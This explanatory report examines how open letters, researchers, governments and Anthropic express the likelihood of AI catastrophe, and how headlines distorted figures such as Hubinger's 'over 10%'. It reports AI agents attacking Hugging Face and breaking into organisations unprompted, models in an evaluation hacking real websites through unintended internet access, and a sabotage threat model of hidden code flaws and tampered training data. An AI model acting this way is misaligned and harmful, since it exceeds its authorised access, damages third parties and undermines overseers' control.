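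Chan and colleagues give many numbers on other subjects. The most important is *r*, which measures whether a growing workforce of AI researchers would outpace the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Earlier work based on historical data estimated *r* at 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress.

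This numerical claim is conditional, so someone can accept it without believing that its conditions will hold. The authors describe mixed evidence on whether a shortage of computing power would slow things down. Deriving a probability of extinction from *r* would also require estimating whether people would lose control and what the systems would do afterwards, and there are no comparable historical data for either. On extinction, at least, the authors instead make a possibilistic argument that the stakes are high enough to justify preparation despite "much uncertainty".

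### Texts that stop short of extinction

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter from employees of AI companies, is worded more cautiously than any of these. Its 1,171 signers wrote of "a real risk" that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The phrase expresses a likelihood in words, but it concerns loss of control, and the signers didn't specify whether the loss would be permanent. The letter is therefore a borderline warning about disempowerment and not an explicit warning about extinction. Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the signers included Amodei, Pachocki and employees of nearly a dozen firms.

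The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz thought this was one reason so many people signed. He thought another was that the letter did not specify "the full nature or scope" of the existential threats, so people could support it without endorsing a particular view of them. He would have liked more explicit language, but thought the letter was about as explicit as it could be without losing signers.

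The letter's website also prints comments from individual signers, who could sign without agreeing on the questions the common text left open. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence laboratory, predicted without qualification that the technology "will lead to unprecedented social and safety risks". Laura Weidinger began her comment conditionally, with "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity".

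The Fields medallists' letter of September 2026 should not be counted as an extinction warning, despite the word "misalignment" in its title. Tao (2026) explained in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the letter grew out of a week of discussions among 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They objected that AI companies treat famous problems as benchmarks, while mathematicians value them mainly for the understanding people gain by working on them. They feared that large numbers of machine-made proofs could damage the training of students and the exchange of ideas. They extended this concern to other kinds of intellectual work, but not to human survival.

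A second appeal from mathematicians that month came closer to stating a probability. On 16 September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society asked its president to treat the pace of AI development as an emergency, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’*. They wrote that people must assume "a significant chance" of AI soon developing superhuman abilities. They gave no likelihood for the danger itself, writing only that the concerns of former AI company employees must not be dismissed as "hype".

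The newspaper inserted "about human extinction" in brackets after the word "concerns". It also reported that Coxon had warned of a 10% chance that AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, combining Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline. A hurried reader could think that the mathematicians had endorsed an estimate that neither they nor Coxon had given.

| Text | Worst outcome named | Likelihood wording | Other numbers |
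|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, January 2015 | "Potential pitfalls" | None | None |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Loss of control, replacement by AI | None | A pause of at least six months |
| Center for AI Safety statement, May 2023 | Extinction | None | None |
| *Science* paper, May 2024 | Extinction | "Could" | At least a third of AI research budgets |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Extinction | "Potential" | None |
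| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | AI that people can't understand or control | "A real risk" | None |
| Fields medallists' letter, September 2026 | Harm to mathematics and intellectual work | "Could" | None |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Extinction | "Could potentially" | Speed and dates of AI progress |

### Why signers can share a priority but not a number

People can compromise on a demand without saying anything they believe to be false, but they can't do the same with a probability. Someone who would prefer a twelve-month pause can honestly ask for at least six months. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 2%, or 60%, can't honestly sign a statement that it is 10%.

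The AI Impacts survey of December 2024 gives a rough idea of how many signatures a statement might lose by including a probability. About a quarter of the respondents put the risk at 1% or less, and 26% put it at 25% or more. If both groups refused to sign a statement that the risk was "about 10%", it would lose about half of its potential signers. A statement that the risk was "at least 10%" would also lose about half, since only 51% gave an answer that high. People who sign open letters are presumably more worried than the average researcher, but they don't necessarily agree with one another more closely.

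"More than 1%" would do much better, because about three-quarters of the respondents could accept it. So disagreement rules out a shared point estimate but not a low bound. However, journalists may report a low bound as the estimate. A researcher who thinks extinction is as likely as not would have good reason not to sign something that might appear under the headline "Experts put risk at 1%".

Any extra claim can lose signers in the same way, even one unrelated to probability. The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed with much of the Fields medallists' letter, including that mathematics faces a crisis. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) explained that he refused mainly because of a passage that called problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. He thinks mathematicians range from those who care most about solving problems to those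 who care most about understanding, and he didn't want to tell a large fraction of them, himself included, that their temperament was wrong. He might have signed a letter without that passage.

A commenter on the 2023 statement had seen the same thing when he helped run a petition asking the *New York Times* not to reveal a blogger's real name. He had deliberately left out any wider criticism of the newspaper or praise of the blogger, and he knew that the narrow wording had led more prominent people to sign. Both cases support the idea that longer texts lose signers, though neither involved a probability.

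Some people who support work on AI risk have no settled estimate to contribute. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), Gowers says he joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be and, given the stakes, wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the question. He reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. If this means 0.1 percentage points, the result is the same whether the risk falls from 50% to 49.9% or from 1% to 0.9%, so he could support the work without choosing between a high estimate and a low one.

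Disagreement and uncertainty still don't explain why organisers never print a list of individual estimates, which wouldn't require anyone to agree. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security came close to this when they published the median and range of estimates from 59 attendees. A public statement could also include a table like the one the LessWrong reader wanted. Some signatories might not want a newspaper to quote their number, particularly if they run a company that builds the systems in question, but nobody seems to have tested how many would refuse.

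One joint text does give a probability of extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that many experts see "around a 10% chance" that AI advances will cause human extinction. They argue that a risk of this size is unacceptable and propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of superintelligence. All four authors are from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so they had far less disagreement to overcome than the hundreds of people who signed the 2023 statement.

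Scher and colleagues report the 10% figure and support it with collections of expert opinion, including the 2023 AI Impacts survey, whose questions covered outcomes other than extinction. They express their own view in words rather than as a probability, writing that developers are "not on track" to solve alignment before superintelligence. Their own credence in extinction, if development continues, is probably well above 10%. They introduce the figure as a concession to less worried readers, asking how governments should respond even if the chance were "only" that high.

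Even four colleagues with similar views borrowed a number rather than agreeing on one of their own. This is weak evidence that groups struggle to state a joint probability, because a modest figure that readers might already accept also suited their argument better. The argument doesn't depend much on the exact figure. They point out that governments already take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely than 10%, in the nuclear industry for example, and by that standard a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable too.

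## Personal estimates in interviews, posts and testimony

People who speak only for themselves can give a probability without anyone else's agreement, and several of the best-known people who warn about AI have done so. They usually give it in a sentence or two, which leaves little room to specify an outcome, a deadline or a condition. The table lists estimates from six of them.

| Who and when | Figure | Outcome | Deadline or condition | How it came up |
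|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, date uncertain | 10–20% | Extinction or "catastrophe", depending on the report | None reported | Not reported |
| Hinton, by August 2026 | 50% | Extinction | None reported | Conversation with an author |
| Hinton, September 2026 | 10% is "not unreasonable" | Death of all humans | Within a decade | BBC interview |
| Musk, date uncertain | 10–20%, or about 20% | Death of everyone, in one report | None reported | Not reported |
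| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | Remark at an Axios event |
| Christiano, 2023 | 22%, 20% and 46% | Takeover, mass death and a ruined future | Mostly within 10 years of powerful AI | Post answering a common question |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | Death of all humans | Within a decade | Volunteered in a reply on X |
| Irving, October 2026 | About 50% | Death of everyone | No deadline | Volunteered in an essay |
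| Christiano, November 2026 | About 20% | Death, enslavement or other serious disruption | Within a year | Lecture |
| Christiano, November 2026 | "Coin flip" | AI takeover | If developers take the fastest route | Lecture |

### Hinton's three figures

Hinton's best-known estimate is 10% to 20%, but reports differ on what it covers and when he gave it. Axios describes it as the chance that AI causes human extinction. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes it as the chance of an "AI-driven catastrophe" and connects it with Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023. Another Axios article says only that he gave the figure "more recently" than others gave theirs. Without a firm date, it is hard to tell whether his view has changed as AI has improved.

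Hinton gave the writer Sebastian Mallaby a much higher figure, 50%. The historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, reports that Hinton chose it "because I haven't got a clue how to estimate the real number". This resembles the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them.

The rule gives each possibility the same probability, so its answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. With only extinction and survival, each gets 50%. If Hinton had split survival into futures under human control and under AI control, extinction would have received a third. His 50% is therefore better evidence of how little he thinks anyone knows than of how dangerous he thinks AI is.

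In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC programme Newsnight that it did not seem unreasonable to put the risk of human extinction from AI in the next ten years at 10%. When asked to confirm this he said yes, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Hubinger's post of the same week gave the same outcome and deadline but put the risk at *over* 10%. Hinton's answer only just counts as a stated probability, because he called the figure reasonable without offering it as his own, and someone whose own estimate was 5% or 25% could say the same.

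Hinton told CNN that people who give such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". That presumably includes him, which helps explain why his own figures differ so much. The difference between 50% and 10% is therefore weak evidence that he became more hopeful.

### Musk, Amodei and Bengio

Published versions of Musk's estimate differ. Garton Ash gives it as a 10–20% chance of "killer robots murdering us all". In September 2026 Axios wrote that Musk had put the risk "as high as 20%", and a separate Axios article put his p(doom) "around 20%". If all three refer to the same remark, the "around 20%" version presents the top of his range as a central estimate. None of these reports gives a time frame or the question he was answering.

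Amodei gave a single figure, 25%, in 2025, but Axios later reported that he had estimated a "10%-25% chance of a catastrophic outcome". The range may combine the 2025 figure with an earlier one. Readers looking for his current view can't tell from the range whether he has an older and a newer estimate or one estimate with wide margins.

Bengio gave no probability of extinction when he testified to Canada's House of Commons in March 2026. International Business Times reported that he called it unacceptable to deploy dangerous models that people could use against us or that could evade human control, and said such models were "on the horizon".

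Bengio has also compared the present course to "playing Russian roulette with humanity". Ord used the same game to illustrate a figure of 1 in 6, and specified the number of bullets. Bengio's comparison, as quoted, doesn't give that number, so recording it as 17% would be a mistake.

### Christiano's breakdown of 2023

Christiano published a much more careful set of estimates on LessWrong in 2023. People often asked him for the probability of a really bad outcome from AI, and some had misinterpreted figures he gave on a podcast, so he answered several versions of the question. The forum post *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces his breakdown.

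| Outcome | Total | Components |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from systems that people build, 7% from smarter systems that AI builds later |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% from takeover, 9% from the other deaths above, 15% from other mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia |

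Christiano used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete. The first two totals overlap because a takeover that kills most people counts towards both. He thought almost all of the takeover risk fell within ten years of powerful AI, so his figures imply that most people would survive at least those ten years in about half of takeovers.

A journalist could truthfully report Christiano's p(doom) as 20%, 22% or 46%, but none of these is his probability of extinction. He explained under the post that by "most" humans he meant more than half. He did not consistently distinguish this outcome from extinction. In his breakdown, he first describes the 9% as the chance that most humans die for reasons other than a takeover, and then as an "additional extinction probability". He acknowledged in a comment that he had been imprecise and had assumed the two outcomes were about equally likely.

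A reader of the forum post questioned whether its categories cover every possible future. If an immortal dictator ruled for a thousand years and things then improved, the future would be neither good nor irreversibly ruined. Someone who thought such futures likely might give a low figure for the third row and still be very worried.

Christiano's ten years begin when someone builds powerful AI, whereas Hubinger's began in September 2026. If powerful AI were still twenty years away, Christiano's 20% could be consistent with almost no danger in the coming decade.

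All of these estimates allow for people's efforts to prevent disaster. Christiano wrote in the comments that his figure for a takeover by AI systems that people build would rise from 15% to about 50% if nobody tried to avoid one. But he thought this condition was ambiguous, because it is hard to say what no policy effort would mean, or to separate voluntary measures from government regulation. Two people could give different conditional estimates because they imagine different amounts of effort.

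He asked readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", and said he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question on different days. The odds at 33% and 66% are about half and double the odds at 50%. Applying the same spread to his 22% estimate for takeover gives a range of about 12% to 36%. By contrast, Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put p(doom) at 99.99%, according to Axios. Taken literally, that means the chance of avoiding doom is 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 1,000.

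Christiano advised people not to adopt his figures. He wrote that only the 15% had much to do with his work, and that he didn't recommend deferring even to that.

### Senator Schumer's question

On 6 December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, held a forum on AI's long-term risks. *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023) included "preventing doomsday scenarios" in the topic. Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) cites people in the room who said he began by asking every participant for their p(doom). One participant called it "kind of surreal" and told Axios that answers varied widely or people declined to give one.

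Axios explains p(doom) as the probability that artificial general intelligence will be disastrous for humanity. It mentions no deadline, so the answers may have varied partly because people had different time frames in mind. It also doesn't attribute any answer to a named person. The forum shows that a powerful politician thought the question worth asking and that some experts refused to answer it, but it adds no public estimates.

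*US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) notes that Schumer's forums were an alternative to the "traditional approach of committee hearings", which he considered insufficient. Asking the same question at an ordinary public hearing would have shown who gave each number, but more people might have declined to answer.

Schumer told reporters afterwards that the panelists had brought a calmer approach to the subject, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*. Axios reports that some people Schumer had expected to be very worried about catastrophic risks were less alarmed. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), he suggested everyone could agree that AI, if left unchecked, poses "both immediate and long-term risks". People whose answers had differed widely could all accept that sentence, much as signers with different estimates could accept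 the one-sentence statement about six months earlier.

### The posts of September 2026

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September 2026. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. The Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes him as saying that AIs "will soon be superhuman systems" that can hack anything and acquire real power and resources. He was less definite about extinction, writing only that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade.

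He also attributed that belief to "the people building AI", so he was describing his colleagues' views as well as expressing his own alarm. He claimed that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and are more afraid in private. If that is true, public estimates from these companies may be lower than private ones. He gave no names or figures, so readers cannot check the claim.

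Hubinger replied that he agreed with Coxon that AI could kill all humans, and put the chance at over 10% within the next decade, according to Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?*. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" do so. In a follow-up, he repeated his company's assessment that present models pose a low risk, and said he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

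Coxon's post contained no probability, so Hubinger introduced the number himself. His agreement with Coxon doesn't imply that he put the probability at 10% by the end of the decade, because that deadline was about four years away and his own was ten.

Marks then added his own warning without giving a number. He wrote that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", Axios reported. This doesn't show how high employees' estimates are, since junior staff could typically put the risk at 1% and senior staff at 3%, or the figures could be 20% and 60%. Another Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg.

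Christiano joined OpenAI's board on Wednesday 9 September. He had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe, but he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). His September warning had no number, although he had published a page of percentages in 2023 and would give more in November. His case is a good reason not to sort people into those who use probabilities and those who don't.

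On 3 October, Irving (2026) gave a higher estimate in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, putting the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Irving had been chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. He thought recent warnings understated the danger, and he called for a pause in AI development.

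Irving wrote that he wasn't claiming precision. He meant the figure to highlight that several fundamental disagreements about AI remain unresolved, and he doubted that anyone would settle them before it was too late to change course. His reasoning is similar to Hinton's explanation for choosing 50%, but Irving concludes from it that people have to act without waiting for better estimates.

He expected human actions over the next two to ten years to determine the outcome. The disaster itself could come later, so his estimate was not a 50% chance of extinction within ten years.

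### How headlines changed Hubinger's figure

Hubinger's estimate was short enough for a headline to include its bound, outcome and deadline. The Tom's Hardware headline, which begins *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, included all three, giving the deadline as the next ten years. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, left out the deadline, but the article's first sentence gave it.

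Other newspapers changed the claim. The Los Angeles Times headline *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* turns the lower bound into a point estimate. A summary above the article restores "more than" but attributes the estimate to several researchers and applies it to "this decade". The body of the article is correct. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) changes the deadline to 2030 and calls the forecaster a "whistleblower" at Anthropic, a word that fits Coxon better than Hubinger. L'Express attributed the estimate to Coxon by name.

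| Report | Figure | Deadline | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | Over 10% | Within the next decade | Hubinger |
| Tom's Hardware, headline | More than 10% | Next 10 years | An Anthropic safety researcher |
| CBS News, headline | More than 10% | None | An Anthropic researcher |
| Los Angeles Times, headline | 10% | None | None |
| Los Angeles Times, summary | More than 10% | "This decade" | Anthropic researchers |
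| The Irish Times, headline | 10% | By 2030 | None |
| L'Express | 10% | Within 10 years | Coxon |

The mistakes about the deadline are easy to understand because Coxon's "by the end of the decade" sounds like Hubinger's "within the next decade", but the two deadlines are about six years apart. If the risk were constant over time, 10% within ten years would mean only about 4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger didn't say the risk was constant, but giving his claim the earlier deadline makes it considerably more alarming, while dropping "over" makes it milder.

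According to the page summary of Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'*, some experts "privately fear a double-digit risk" of extinction within a decade. This mistakenly combines Coxon's description of private fears, which included no numbers, with a number Hubinger gave in public. The wording suggests that someone leaked a secret estimate.

At the Hinton Lectures in November 2026, after the period counted here, Christiano said there was a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year problems with misaligned AI would prevent people from living normally, because they were dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage. He separately put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if AI is built as quickly and easily as possible, but gave no deadline for that estimate.

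*OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) mentions the one-year deadline in its headline but not the 20%. Its opening says the best odds of averting a takeover "over the next year or so" may be a coin toss. This attaches the deadline from Christiano's first estimate to his second and drops the condition about speed. Anyone who read only the opening would think he gave a 50% chance of takeover within about a year, which he didn't.

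Christiano's 20% estimates from 2023 and 2026 cover different harms and periods. In 2023 he gave 20% for the death of most humans within ten years of powerful AI, whenever that arrived. In 2026 he gave 20% for a much broader range of harms, but within a single year. His 2026 "coin flip" for going as fast as possible is close to the 50% he gave in 2023 for a takeover if nobody tried to prevent one, although the two conditions aren't quite the same. He may have changed his mind less about how dangerous a reckless approach would be than about how soon the danger could arrive.

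### Whether the number drew the attention

Several headlines led with Hubinger's 10%, and Hinton discussed it on the BBC, which may suggest that the estimate made the September warnings famous. His post had more than 10 million views, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Lichtenberg reports 6.1 million for the resignation post of Jan Leike, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in May 2024.

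Coxon's post, which had no number, drew over 110 million views by Axios's count that week, roughly eleven times as many as Hubinger's. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, later gave a figure of more than 170 million for Coxon's thread. Most people who saw the warning on X could therefore have seen it without Hubinger's estimate. However, views don't measure how many people read a post carefully, and some viewers probably arrived after seeing the 10% in the news.

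Earlier warnings don't clearly show that numbers attract more attention either. Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% had circulated without causing a comparable reaction. Neither Leike's post nor one by Mrinank Sharma gave a probability. Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, warned that "the world is in peril", and his post got roughly 1 million views in two days. Warnings without numbers have had both very small and very large audiences by these standards.

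Timing is another possible explanation. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on their own initiative, and Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations. DT Next's *Loss of control* says its writer met Soares in May and decided that writing about AI as a threat to human existence was premature at best. The writer wrote about it anyway after the attacks, before Coxon resigned. Coxon cited the Hugging Face attack as a warning that had made agreements to slow down more feasible.

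Other news may have helped. Klainerman points out that OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, on the day Coxon resigned. Lichtenberg thinks that growing public opposition to data centres had made people more receptive, and that the attention Coxon's post was already getting may have partly driven its further spread. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, which encouraged critics to treat the warnings as marketing.

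Hubinger replied so soon after Coxon's post that the public had hardly any time to react to the post alone, so nobody can say how the story would have developed without the 10% figure. The figure clearly influenced the headlines and gave journalists something definite to ask other experts about. But the view counts make it less likely that the figure was the main reason so many people saw the original warning, and at least one journalist had already come to take extinction seriously because of the summer's attacks, without any new estimate of its probability.

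## Likelihood in official reports and company safety documents

Hubinger posted his estimate as an individual, whereas government declarations and company safety reports represent institutions. These documents usually describe the likelihood of catastrophe in words rather than numbers. Governments have written of "potential" for catastrophic harm, an international panel has reported that experts disagree, and Anthropic has rated the danger from its own models as "very low" or "low". These statements address different questions, which readers can easily confuse.

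### The Bletchley Declaration

In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They wrote that "substantial risks may arise" from deliberate misuse of the most capable AI models or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They also saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm".

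These phrases are heavily hedged. A risk is already only a possibility, so saying that it "may arise" adds a second layer of uncertainty. "Substantial" could mean that the harm is probable or that it would be large. The governments didn't mention extinction or define "catastrophic", so the declaration is at most a borderline extinction warning.

The Bletchley Declaration gives no reason for omitting a probability. It says that the relevant capabilities "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict", which would be a reason to omit one. It also accepts that countries might classify risks differently according to their own circumstances and laws. To include a figure, the American and Chinese governments would have had to agree on the size of the danger, and so far they had agreed mainly to study it.

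### International reports on losing control

The summit led to a series of scientific reports, chaired by Bengio, on the risks of general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". This is slightly weaker than disempowerment, because people might still find a path later. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) also cautioned that even an irreversible loss of control over some systems is "not necessarily catastrophic".

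The panel wrote in its interim report, first published in May 2024, that the likelihood of "extreme control failures" remained "highly contentious". Experts disagreed about whether developers would soon build sufficiently capable AI agents, and whether safety measures would be ready in time. The panel thought expert opinion could offer some guidance while research was scarce, but could not replace research. It noted that several hundred researchers had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, but that the statement didn't explicitly refer to loss of control.

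By January 2025 the panel had grouped experts by their views on loss of control. Some considered it "implausible", some considered it "likely to occur", and others saw it as "a modest-likelihood risk" that deserved attention because of its severity. The panel also wrote that some experts "give credence to" the worst outcome, the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. That wording implies a probability above zero but gives no figure.

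The sentence gives the range of expert opinion but not how many experts hold each view. It would be true whether five experts in a hundred considered loss of control likely or eighty did. Surveys such as those by AI Impacts at least show how many respondents gave each answer.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda for making AI safe, quotes a longer version of the passage. In that version, the disagreement concerned loss of control "within the next several years", and there was "broad consensus" that existing general-purpose AI lacked the capabilities to cause it. The short version omits the time frame, which matters because an expert could consider loss of control implausible within five years and likely within thirty.

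The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gave a different explanation, listing a lack of "uncertainty estimation" about future capabilities and tendencies among the gaps in the evidence. The panel concluded that there was still too little evidence to determine reliably whether, and how, the abilities and tendencies of today's AI would lead to a risk of losing control. It had more evidence than a year earlier, including evidence that models could distinguish tests from real use, but according to Axios it still found that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control.

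Disagreement and missing evidence are different reasons for not giving a probability. When experts disagree, a report can print the range of their estimates. But if the evidence is inadequate, even a unanimous estimate might be a shared guess, so a scientific panel has good reason not to present it as a finding. A lack of evidence doesn't make the risk small, and individual panel members can still have their own probability estimates. Bengio has spoken publicly about the danger in much stronger terms than the reports use.

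### What Anthropic's ratings measure

Companies make narrower assessments of the danger from particular models. Anthropic expects to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk every three to six months under a policy it adopted in February 2026. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), rated four threats and focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model.

| Threat | What would happen | Rating in February 2026 |
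|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A model uses its access inside an organisation to make a later catastrophe more likely | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Automated research | AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power, or an AI with dangerous goals exploits the new technology | "Very low" |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals or small groups use AI to obtain them | "Very low but not negligible" |
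| New chemical or biological weapons | Better-resourced groups use AI to create weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems", so the term covers more than extinction.

The sabotage rating does not specify a time frame. Anthropic considered eight ways a misaligned model could make a later disaster more likely, none of them a disaster in itself. For example, the model could hide a security weakness in the company's code for a later model to exploit, or tamper with the data used to train its successor. The model would act now, but the harm might come years later.

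Anthropic assesses two kinds of risk for each threat. The marginal risk is what Anthropic's systems add to the danger from other developers' systems. The absolute risk is what the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices. Neither is a forecast of the total risk from AI, since some developers may be less careful and future models will probably be more capable.

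The ratings have no numerical ranges, and the words don't form a clear scale. In its overall conclusion, Anthropic called the risk "low" for every threat, including the three it had rated "very low". It also called the risk from automated research "low" in one passage and "very low" in another. These descriptions don't contradict each other, because anything very low is also low, but a reader who sees "low" alone can't tell whether it is a separate, higher category.

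Anthropic did not state a probability for automated research, explaining that the probabilities were difficult to assess and that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". Disagreement evidently makes it hard for a single company to state a number, as it does for the hundreds of signers of an open letter.

Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic used numbers freely, mostly to describe what its models could do. None of the 16 technical employees it surveyed thought there was a better than even chance that Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. A score below 0.6 on an internal test of research skills would have led Anthropic to rule out equivalence to such a researcher, but the model scored 0.613. Anthropic relied on other evidence, including the survey, to conclude that the model was still far from automating the company's research.

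One number does concern the likelihood of catastrophe. As an example of the sabotage it was most worried about, Anthropic mentioned actions that would raise the probability of a global catastrophe by at least 50% relative to its existing level. Like Amodei's remark that extra time could "greatly reduce" the risk, this describes a change in the probability without giving the starting level.

METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support the "very low" rating. One of its complaints was that the overall argument lacked analytical rigour. This complaint concerns the reasoning rather than the size of the risk, which could be very low even if Anthropic failed to show it. The dispute is harder to settle because the rating has no number attached, and showing that a risk is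 below 0.01% takes much stronger evidence than showing that it is below 5%.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment, the danger from models that pursue bad goals of their own, as "very low" for most of a year. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk from the models in use that summer "very low, but not fully negligible". The February report used nearly the same words. When Anthropic assessed the more powerful Claude Mythos Preview, it called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Because there was no scale, nobody outside the company could tell how close the increased risk was to the top of the "very low" category.

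The next system card, a document that companies publish with a new model, covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and exists in at least two editions. In one, Anthropic wrote that "our overall assessment remains that risk is very low". The other has the same sentence without the word "very". Both present the rating as unchanged, so anyone quoting the card needs to specify the edition.

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its general rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic wrote in the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that the change reflected "our increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

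Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), went through the August assessment step by step. Anthropic defined the risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned models after allowing for its safeguards. It then divided the main part of this risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each of these,

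risk = *p* × *h* × *u*,

where *p* is the probability that the misalignment occurs, *h* is the harm to expect if it does, and *u* is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Anthropic's method resembles Carlsmith's multiplication of premises, but Anthropic argued for the size of the factors in words such as "very unlikely" and "likely to be mitigated". The result is also an expected amount of harm, not a probability, so different probabilities can give the same result. A 0.1% chance of a disaster that kills a million people and a 1% chance of one that kills 100,000 both give an expected 1,000 deaths. Translating "low" into a chance of catastrophe would therefore be a mistake even if Anthropic had published a figure for the expected harm.

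According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought its arguments supported a rating of "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less sure of them. Greater uncertainty about such arguments should raise the rating. For example, if the risk is 0.1% when the company's argument is right and 5% when it is wrong, someone who is 99% confident in the argument should put the overall risk at about 0.15% (0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5%). Someone who is 90% confident should put it at about 0.59%, roughly four times as high, and most of that risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

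Mowshowitz agreed that "low" was the better rating but doubted some of the reasoning. Anthropic relied partly on its ability to notice misbehaviour. Yet in one evaluation its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and the company found out only through a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. He also doubted that Anthropic could rule out misalignment in general by showing that eight particular routes to disaster were unlikely. People tend to prepare for the dangers on their own list, so success against those is weaker evidence about dangers they haven't thought of.

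### Anthropic's "low" and Hubinger's 10%

About a month after Anthropic called the risk from its models low, the head of its alignment science team put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. The two claims differ in almost every respect, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

| | Anthropic's assessment, August 2026 | Hubinger's post, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026, including the unreleased "Model 2" | AI in general; his main worry is future superintelligence |
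| Period | Current use, including ways that today's models could corrupt later ones | The next decade |
| Outcome | Catastrophic harm | Death of all humans |
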